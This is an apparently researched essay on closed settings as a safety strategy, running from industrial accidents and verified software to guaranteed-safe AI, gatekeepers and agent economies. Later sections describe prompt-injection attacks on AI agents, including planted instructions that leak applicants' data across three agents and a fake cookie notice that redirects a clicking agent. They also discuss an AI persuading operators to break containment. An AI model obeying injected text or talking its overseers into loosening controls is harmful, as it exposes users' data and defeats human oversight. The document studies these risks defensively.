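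Scott's worst cases, such as forced collectivisation in the Soviet Union, also required a government with great confidence in its plans and a population too weak to resist. A warehouse owner has much less power and loses money if the plan is bad, as General Motors did with its robots. The argument therefore applies more strongly to streets and airspace, whose users cannot easily go elsewhere, than to a private building.

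Floridi's worry about enveloping is also most serious in shared places. He fears that people will gradually build a world that suits machines and then have to fit themselves into it. Robbins gives two examples. Drivers who cannot afford a driverless car might have to use crumbling roads while the money goes to roads for machines. If machines came to rely on sensors implanted in people, they would not detect anyone who refused an implant to protect their privacy.

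Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, expresses the worry using an older distinction between a world, in which people can act freely, and an environment, to which they can only react. In practice, much depends on whether people can refuse. They can wash up by hand if they dislike dishwashers, but they still have to cross a city's roads even if they dislike the layout. Floridi's answer is to decide in advance what kind of world people want, rather than to stop enveloping.

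### What people get in return

Uniformity can save a great deal of money. McLean's company put the cost of loading its first container ship in 1956 at about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. Savings on that scale helped make imported goods cheap, even for people living far from a port. Tomato growers saved five to seven dollars a ton, according to Winner, and Charlton and colleagues report that consumers also gained from lower prices.

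Machines can also take over dangerous work. Florida's orange pickers climb ladders with bags of fruit, work that Huffman describes as hard and dangerous. A machine that shakes the trunk and catches the oranges removes the risk of falling, but the pickers lose their jobs.

Disabled people can benefit when a machine needs the same surroundings as they do. Winner notes that in the 1970s disabled Americans drew attention to the many buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out of public life. Ramps, wide doorways and level floors help both people in wheelchairs and robots on wheels, and a building owner who would not pay for them to serve only one might pay if they served both. Platform doors also protect blind passengers from falling onto the track.

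Kerb ramps suit both delivery robots and wheelchair users, but both may need the same ramp at once. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. The robot's designers had apparently not considered that this might happen.

### A checklist for the full cost

Anyone who proposes a closed setting should count four kinds of cost, whoever pays them.

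- Capital includes changes to the site, the products and other companies' equipment, as well as the machine. American ports spent $2.3 billion on container facilities from 1973 to 1989, according to Frontier Economics' *The development of shipping containers*, and platform doors in New York would cost about $55 million per station. Output lost during the conversion also counts. Rodrigue and colleagues point out that a port may have to run its old and new systems side by side.
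- Lost flexibility covers the products, layouts and uses that the new arrangement rules out, and the price of reversing it. A chip maker that puts its wafers in sealed pods needs every future machine to accept those pods.
- Upkeep means inspecting the fences, repainting the markings, correcting the maps and pruning the trees for as long as the machine operates. The budget should name who does this and what happens if they stop.
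- Burdens on people outside include lost time, work, access and choice. Suppose closing a street to pedestrians saves a delivery company $200,000 a year but adds three minutes a day to the journeys of 2,000 people. Over 250 working days they lose 25,000 hours. Even at $10 an hour, that is worth $250,000, which is more than the company saves.

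## Does a simpler system make safety easier to prove?

A simpler system usually makes safety easier to prove, because there are fewer hazards to cover and fewer ways for one part to interfere with another. Fences, platform doors and tracking units control who can reach a hazard but leave it in place. Engineers can also redesign the system to contain less of the hazard, or none. For example, if a factory keeps no toxic gas on site, its engineers don't have to prove that gas detectors work.

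### What you don't have can't leak

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, developed this idea under the name of inherent safety. IChemE, Britain's institution for chemical engineers, quotes his definition: "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from IChemE's American counterpart AIChE, traces his 1978 lecture "What You Don't Have Can't Leak" to an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974. The plant kept cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so it turned to vapour as soon as it escaped. The explosion killed 28 people. According to IChemE, the consequences would have been much less severe if the cyclohexane had been cooler or the control room farther away.

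AIChE lists four ways to make a process inherently safer: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. According to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*, Kletz's 1984 list included "limitation of effects" but not simplification.

All four apply to the pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, which stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that boils at 39 °C. In December 1984 water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of it. The reaction boiled the liquid, and the gas spread over the city and killed thousands of people.

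- Minimize means keeping less of the material. The plant made methyl isocyanate only to turn it into pesticide, so the large stock was a convenience. DuPont later developed a process that consumes the chemical as fast as it produces it.
- Substitute means using something less dangerous. Chemists can make the same pesticide by combining the ingredients in a different order, which never produces methyl isocyanate, although one of the ingredients, phosgene, is itself a poison gas.
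- Moderate means using milder conditions. Methyl isocyanate reacts more slowly when cold, and the plant had a refrigeration unit for its tanks, but staff had shut it down months earlier.
- Simplify means removing unnecessary complexity. Fewer pipes and valves around the tank would have left fewer routes for water, though people still dispute which route it took.

The plant also had protective equipment, including a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. The flare was out of service, and the scrubber could not have neutralised so much gas. Any safety proof that relied on these devices would have needed evidence that each was working and large enough. If the site had held only ten kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the release could not have exceeded ten kilograms plus whatever the plant made before somebody stopped it, even if every device had failed.

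### Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable

In 1979 part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that some systems will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Any one of them alone would have been easy to handle. Together they misled the operators, who followed their training and made the situation worse.

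Perrow blamed two properties of the nuclear plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's failure spreads to others before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can at least understand why it failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can usually find another teacher or postpone a class. If a system with both properties could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow wanted its owners to abandon, shrink or redesign it.

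Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so 20 parts make 190 pairs and a 21st part adds 20 more. Suppose accidents begin at a rate λ, a new device stops a share d of them, and the device starts accidents of its own at a rate μ. The new accident rate is

λ(1 − d) + μ,

so the device helps only if μ is less than dλ. The second term can be real. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

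Duplicating a device helps less when the same cause can disable both copies. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as cold weather, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands. The psychologist James Reason pointed out another drawback: layers of automatic defences make a system hard to understand for the people who run it.

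### The argument with Perrow

Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini drew on studies of US air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian power grid. This school of thought attributes good safety records to factors such as technical expertise, close attention to small problems, and having several people check the same task.

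Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, disagree with both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. So the Berkeley examples show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, which Perrow never denied.

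Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow graded whole industries when he should have graded individual designs. He classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none has ever detonated by accident, while mining, which he rated as much less complex, has always been dangerous. Safety measures don't always add complexity, and some, such as replacing a toxic material or separating two processes, can reduce it. Leveson and colleagues rank duplicate parts and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safer.

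Accidents can happen even when no component has failed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief, normal signal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The airliner that overran a wet runway had the same kind of flaw in its specification.

Perrow's reply to the Berkeley school relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained them better than the Berkeley school's did, partly because rival groups within the organisations protected their own interests and failed to learn from mistakes. But Perrow's later judgements narrow his theory. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima to bad management and says that complexity and coupling only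 contributed. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a long safe record cannot refute the theory, since the inevitable accident may not have happened yet.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is therefore hard to test, but the design advice does not depend on it. Perrow recommends modules that can fail separately, and Leveson similarly recommends decoupling. Both accept that such designs are often less efficient. For example, a plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in the first stage can then spread to the second.

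### Programming languages with less in them

Software engineers can simplify a program by giving up parts of the programming language. SPARK is a restricted form of the language Ada, designed so that tools can prove properties of programs written in it. Suppose a procedure sets x to 1 and then sets y to 2. Afterward x is still 1, unless both names refer to the same variable, in which case x is 2. SPARK forbids calls that would make x and y the same variable here, so a tool can analyze x without checking every other name in the program.

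The Ravenscar profile restricts how an Ada program runs several tasks at once. The program must create all its tasks at the start, and none of them may end. Engineers can then calculate the longest time each task could take to finish. If task i needs Cᵢ of processor time, and each more urgent task j needs Cⱼ once every Tⱼ, the longest response time Rᵢ satisfies

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This version leaves out time spent waiting for shared data. Suppose the most urgent task needs 2 ms every 10 ms, the next needs 5 ms every 20 ms, and a third needs 12 ms every 50 ms. The third task always finishes within 28 ms, comfortably before its next turn. In an unrestricted program, a rare event might start two more copies of the second task. The tasks would then demand 119 percent of the processor's time, and the third could miss its deadline. Ravenscar rules this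 out, at the cost of programs that can adapt to sudden changes in workload.

### A small kernel with a long proof

An operating system's kernel is the part with complete control over the computer. Mainstream kernels have millions of lines of code, so nobody can realistically expect them to be free of faults. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the functions that cannot work outside the kernel. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel isolates those programs from one another.

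Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built the seL4 kernel, says the original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The first proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing, writing and proving the kernel took about 25 person-years. The proof showed that the C code does exactly what its specification describes, and later proofs showed that the kernel can keep one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a proved property since 2009.

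The kernel's small size was essential to the proof. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have needed about 100 times the work. Splitting a specification into k independent modules could in theory divide the work by k, but a microkernel's functions depend on each other too closely for this to help much.

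The project also publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. An automatic check of the compiler's output has since removed the need for that assumption on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other assumptions that remain.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What builders can do |
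|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | A programmer's mistake in about 340 lines | Review it by hand |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right state | A mistake in about 1,200 lines | Review it by hand |
| Devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel | A faulty driver | Prove the driver correct |
| The hardware works as its model predicts | Radiation, tampering or overheating | Protect the computer and keep it within its limits |
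| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | A program learns something from how long another takes | Limit shared timing, which is still a research problem |

The hardware assumption is partly about the computer's surroundings, so even a proof about software may hold only if the computer is kept in a locked, cooled box. The proofs also cover only kernels running on a single processor core. Proofcraft, a company that specialises in these proofs, closed two other gaps in 2026. It verified the version of the kernel for real-time systems on one family of processors and completed the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm (Proofcraft, 2026).

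### Omohundro's claim

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that engineers can design systems whose safety they can formally verify. Sceptics often cite the proof that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Omohundro answers that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they choose which ones to write.

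For software, the evidence supports him. SPARK, Ravenscar and seL4 all give something up to make proof easier, as did the software for line 14 of the Paris metro, which programmers developed together with its proof. Results from late 2026 suggest that he may have overstated how much redesign is necessary. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 existing libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol code without modifying it.

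These proofs establish particular security properties, whereas seL4's covers everything in the kernel's specification. Still, they show that the work of writing proofs, which forced seL4 to be so small, is no longer the main obstacle. The remaining obstacle is the material that people have to trust. A computer can check Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines of proof, but people must check the 26,000 lines it rests on, which describe the processor and state what the code should do. A simpler system still helps, because it usually needs a shorter description.

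Omohundro extends the claim to physical systems, arguing that engineers already have models and design rules for bridges, chips and chemical plants. This works best when the designer controls everything that affects safety. A proof that a drone's software obeys its specification does not show that the drone's map includes a crane put up overnight. Designing for proof can simplify a machine without simplifying anything it can affect, so proving that a program cannot harm another system is harder still. The proof would need a model of that system too, including its undiscovered faults.

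### Checking where the risk went

Reducing a hazard in one place can increase it somewhere else. Suppose a plant replaces its large tank of toxic liquid with one a tenth of the size. The large tank took 20 rail deliveries a year on a line outside the town, but the small one needs 100 lorry deliveries a year through the town centre. Assume that either tank would fail on average once in 10,000 years and that one delivery in 100,000 ends in a serious spill.

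| | Large tank | Small tank |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the tank fails | 50 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year from the tank | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Deaths per delivery spill | 5 | 10 |
| Expected deaths a year from deliveries | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.006 | 0.0105 |

The plant itself is now ten times safer, but the expected number of deaths has risen by 75 percent. If the lorries went round the town and a spill killed three people on average, expected deaths would fall to 0.0035, and the small tank would be the better choice. These averages don't show the worst case, which is 50 deaths in one accident with the large tank and ten with the small one. People may reasonably accept a slightly higher average to avoid the larger disaster.

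Analysts check whether a simplification has moved a hazard elsewhere by comparing the old and new designs across the whole chain, from suppliers and transport to maintenance and waste. A common method is the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow or reverse flow. The team has to repeat the study after a simplification, because the change may have created new hazards. The comparison must also include different kinds of harm. In the 1930s manufacturers began replacing toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer.

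Procedures can shift risk too. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a pilot who sees danger on the runway and aborts a landing. This is almost always safe at a quiet airfield, but at busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor a single controller has enough information to prevent this, so the airport has to change its procedures or its layout.

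A microkernel also moves complexity elsewhere, since somebody still has to write the file system and the drivers. But a faulty driver in an ordinary kernel can corrupt the whole computer, while seL4 can confine it to the memory and devices it has permission to use. Heiser describes systems that run an unmodified Linux driver confined this way. Its faults cannot spread to the rest of the system as long as the hardware also restricts the device's access to memory. The driver may be as unreliable as before, and Heiser advises against using it for safety-critical devices.

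## Which uses of advanced AI could be given a closed setting?

The best candidates for a closed setting are jobs in which an AI can affect only a few things and engineers already understand how those things behave, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning deliveries. A chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone is a poor candidate. Designers can also close a setting in software by limiting which data may influence an AI's actions, and they have working systems of this kind to test.

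### How guaranteed safe AI would work

Guaranteed safe AI puts a check between an AI and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the check into three parts. The world model describes what each of the AI's outputs would do. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI's inner workings can stay opaque because the proof is about the AI's effects.

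Suppose an AI schedules power stations on a grid that can tolerate a gap of up to 1 GW between supply and demand. The world model predicts that demand tomorrow evening will be between 29.4 and 30.6 GW. The verifier can check a plan without an exact forecast, provided demand will stay within this range. If the AI schedules 30.3 GW, the gap cannot exceed 0.9 GW, so the verifier accepts the plan. If it schedules 30.5 GW, the gap could reach 1.1 GW, so the verifier rejects it.

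David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, wants a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition C in an infinite family I:

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every C in I.

Testing can cover only a sample of the possible prompts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) points out that testing can prove a fault exists, but finding none is little evidence that the system has no faults on prompts nobody tried.

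Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by level. At level 0, nobody has written the assumptions down. Higher levels include models that experts have audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Engineers have written adequate models by hand where the environment is "known or controllable". For more complicated environments, the paper suggests that AI could write the model as a readable program for people to audit. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

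A deployed system should also keep checking its assumptions and switch to a backup if any of them fails. If demand on the example grid reached 30.9 GW, the backup would have to keep the grid running, because nobody can safely switch the grid off.

Some of the paper's suggestions need much smaller world models, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in a set place or for a limited time. The proof for the DNA machine would cover only sequences that somebody had already identified as dangerous.

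### Grids, supply chains and solar panels

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, thinks the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is solid and small disturbances do not grow unpredictably. She thinks it is less suitable where the result depends on what particular people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out.

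Averaging over many households makes total electricity demand predictable only if people act independently. If each of a million households independently has a 2 percent chance of running a kettle at a given moment, about 20,000 kettles will be on, rarely more than 300 above or below that. But if a tenth of the households turn on their kettles at half-time in a televised football match, 100,000 will be on at once. The grid's world model therefore has to include the football fixtures, or a range of demand wide enough to cover such surges.

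Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is so open-ended that writing a formal specification of safe conversation seems intractable. Dalrymple has suggested robots that avoid this problem by speaking to people only through a highly structured script. They would install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. People could read every line of a 50-sentence script before the robot starts work, but they couldn't read all 10⁶⁰ possible sequences if the robot composed its own 20-word sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

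The script makes only the conversation a closed setting. An old roof may still have a rotten beam or a nest under the tiles, so a fenced solar farm would be an easier first site than a street of houses.

Each of these uses is narrow, but Ammann argues that many of them together could reach a large part of the economy. This breadth would come from a standard process for producing applications, much as Siemens has adapted the proved software of Paris line 14 for metros in other cities.

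I find this plausible, but the amount of work each new application takes matters a great deal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals in that one industry and then built mathematical models of its processes. This work is still needed even if proofs become easier to produce.

One application can also make another's assumptions false. Dalrymple's 2024 document gives the example of a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. An AI planning the response to an epidemic could meet its own specification and still push demand outside the range that the grid's AI relies on. He therefore wanted world models from different fields to fit together. But each application benefits less from being narrow as engineers have to connect more of these models.

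### Why ARIA changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. The programme aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as grid balancing or clinical trials.

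Dalrymple also hoped that if a demonstration convinced scientists that the approach worked, rival developers might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simplified game-theory model, they would agree only if the approach could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

AI then advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency abandoned its plan to fund a team to train specialised models because he expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and proof.

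The agency then cancelled the second phase of its cyber-physical applications, in which software would have controlled physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI, which people can use for serious harm as well as for good, might not be made openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

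None of this shows that an enclosed grid controller would fail, because ARIA cancelled the second phase before anyone could find out. But the same evidence does count against the larger hope that gatekeepers would contain the most powerful AI. A gatekeeper around one AI does not protect anybody from a similar AI that somebody else runs without one, whereas a fence around a robot protects the people near it whatever other factories do.

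The plan still includes physical uses. ARIA is letting the first-phase projects finish, and Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the programme ends in 2027, which leaves little time for a trial on real equipment.

The turn to cybersecurity is partly an attempt to close settings again. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires, which enforced the assumption that outsiders could not send commands. Many of those connections now run over the internet. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure them. A firewall could largely enforce the same assumption in software, though it would not stop somebody with a stolen password.

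### Keeping data from giving orders

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, for example by searching files or sending emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* traces a basic weakness of these agents to the fact that language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of text. If an agent reads a web page containing the words "email the accounts to this address", it may obey them. This is called indirect prompt injection.

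CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes in advance which data may influence which actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague called Priya.

1. A privileged model, which sees the request and descriptions of the tools but not the notes, writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, email the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the summary, it passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
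3. The software keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Before using a tool, it checks the data against security policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

A hostile sentence in the notes cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The design keeps the sentence away from the model that chooses the actions, so nobody has to recognise it as hostile or keep it out of the notes.

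The sentence can still make the summary false. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", the sentence can also affect which branch the program takes. The guarantee is only that every action the program takes was already in the plan.

### The price in unfinished tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent divided among four specialists. Running every agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five AI models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The researchers set no security policies, so these losses came from fixing the plans in advance.

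Earlier results with a single agent look much worse. *AgentSys (2026)* reports that CaMeL, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 30 percent of the ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw (2026)* reports almost the same result, with 29 of 97 tasks completed and no successful attacks in 629 attempts. Without CaMeL, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 71 percent of these tasks on average. Most of those models are stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so CaMeL accounts for only part of the difference.

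Many tasks fail under CaMeL because the agent cannot know what to do until it has read something. "Do whatever the landlord asks in the letter" is an extreme case, since the instructions are in the untrusted data. A person would read the letter and then decide what to do. CaMeL deliberately prevents the agent from working this way, because an attacker could hijack it if the letter's contents determined its next action.

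### Two safe agents can make an unsafe pair

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy. When one agent gives work to another, the first becomes the second's user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with three agents, all running CaMeL.

The researchers asked the lead agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The lead agent put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned two messages and sent the applicants' details to the outside address. Each agent had followed its plan correctly. In the assume-guarantee terms used earlier, the third agent's guarantee depended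 on an assumption that no other agent guaranteed.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The lead agent now writes "send the attached content to the attached recipient", and the planning model never reads the attachments. This lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts on each of four models.

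| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Good models may still need such restrictions, which are most useful against attackers who keep trying. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without them, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers change theirs when they fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

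### Typed tools and open screens

CaMeL works best when an agent has a short list of tools with clear meanings. A command to send an email specifies the recipient, the subject and the text, so software can check each one. Many agents instead use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. A click at a given point might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

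*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to such agents. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo's tasks. The system kept up to 57 percent of frontier models' performance.

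The long plans also gave attackers more steps to exploit. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The agent had added no action to the plan, so the guarantee still held. They tried checking the screen against other information, but they expect any defence against this kind of attack to be probabilistic.

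*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies the restriction when the agent acts, rather than to its plan. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. While looking for a checkout code in the user's emails, the agent reads an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. The software traces each product in the basket to its source, and a policy requires that source to be the user's order history. The software therefore blocks the pills and tells the agent where to find an acceptable product.

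The agent completes more tasks because it can read before it plans. Across four benchmarks, this approach cut the success rate of attacks from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent, while the task success rate rose by up to 12.7 percent. The software enforces most rules without relying on a language model's judgement. But a language model drafted most of the policies from a few examples, and a missing or badly written policy leaves a gap in the protection.

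### A separate market for AI agents

Restricting one agent does not restrict what thousands of agents do together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents trading with one another could cause something similar across the wider economy. They propose "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents trade under special rules, partly separated from human markets.

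For example, two assistants might try to book the same holiday flat for different users. One could give way in return for a currency that only agents use, then spend it on a later request. Regulators could control how people exchange this currency for ordinary money, so that a collapse among the agents would spread less easily to the wider economy.

The protection would be partial. If people have bought £50 million of the agents' currency and can convert only £1 million a day back into pounds, the limit slows a panic, but the owners can still lose the whole £50 million. A shop whose agents order its stock would also run out if the market stopped, whatever currency the agents used. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the separation depends on how much of the economy comes to pass through the agents' market.

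Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed market "would be useless", since people want agents to book real flats. The doors on a metro platform also have to open to be useful, but a single operator decides when they open, whereas any company could connect its agents directly to ordinary markets. Without coordination, Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers around it.

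*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, describes the openings in more detail. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and some would have to pay a deposit that they would lose if they misbehaved. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when it looked dangerous.

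The group calls the central difficulty the "leakage problem", meaning that every channel that makes the market useful can also let harm out. Human checks may not keep up. If 10,000 agents each make one deal a minute and 1 percent of the deals affect the outside world, people have to check 100 deals a minute. At two minutes per check, that takes 200 people working at once. A capable system might also learn to manipulate the people doing the checks.

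Later designs add further controls. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract (2026)* uses a form of admission control, requiring every agent to pass an individual safety certification before it enters the market. Individual certification can miss leaks that arise when agents work together, as happened with the three CaMeL agents, which were each secure alone but leaked data together. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies (2026)* proposes a simulated economy where agents can test an action before taking it in the real one. This would help only as far as the simulation predicted how people and other agents would respond.

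Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. A company could, for example, let agents from its own warehouses trade delivery slots with one another. The company would own every agent, could limit their deals to a timetable, and could go back to last week's timetable if the market failed.

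## Does a closed setting hold when the AI inside is general and capable?

A closed setting can hold around a general and capable AI if everything the AI sends out is narrow enough to check. Such an AI is harder to enclose than a robot arm because it can influence the people who read its answers and may find gaps in the enclosure that its builders missed. Much of its value also comes from use in settings that nobody can close, and other people may run a similar model without an enclosure.

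### Readers are part of the environment

An AI on an isolated computer still affects the world through whoever reads its screen. If that person can connect the computer to a network, the safety argument depends on the AI not persuading them to do it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 text conversations to test how persuasive AI is. Its human rivals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave 21 pence more after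 talking to an AI than after a neutral conversation, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. A cap on words and speed is easy to enforce, like the speed limit on a robot arm near people, and nobody has to judge what the AI writes. But the cap still leaves the AI as persuasive as those champions.

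The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. This decline matters for elections, but it helps little if the reader has already connected the computer.

Covert persuasion in ordinary use appears to be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of use moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues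 that the persuasion found in studies has not shown up in the real world.

These results are less reassuring for a closed setting, because an operator whose job is to read an AI's recommendations cannot change the subject, and the AI needs to persuade only one operator. If each of 200 operators independently has a 1 percent chance per year of being talked into breaking a rule, the chance that at least one will break a rule in a given year is 87 percent.

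Warning readers may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues studied. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs, found no detectable reduction when people knew only that the AI would try to persuade them. In any case, nobody can warn readers about an aim the developer does not know the AI has.

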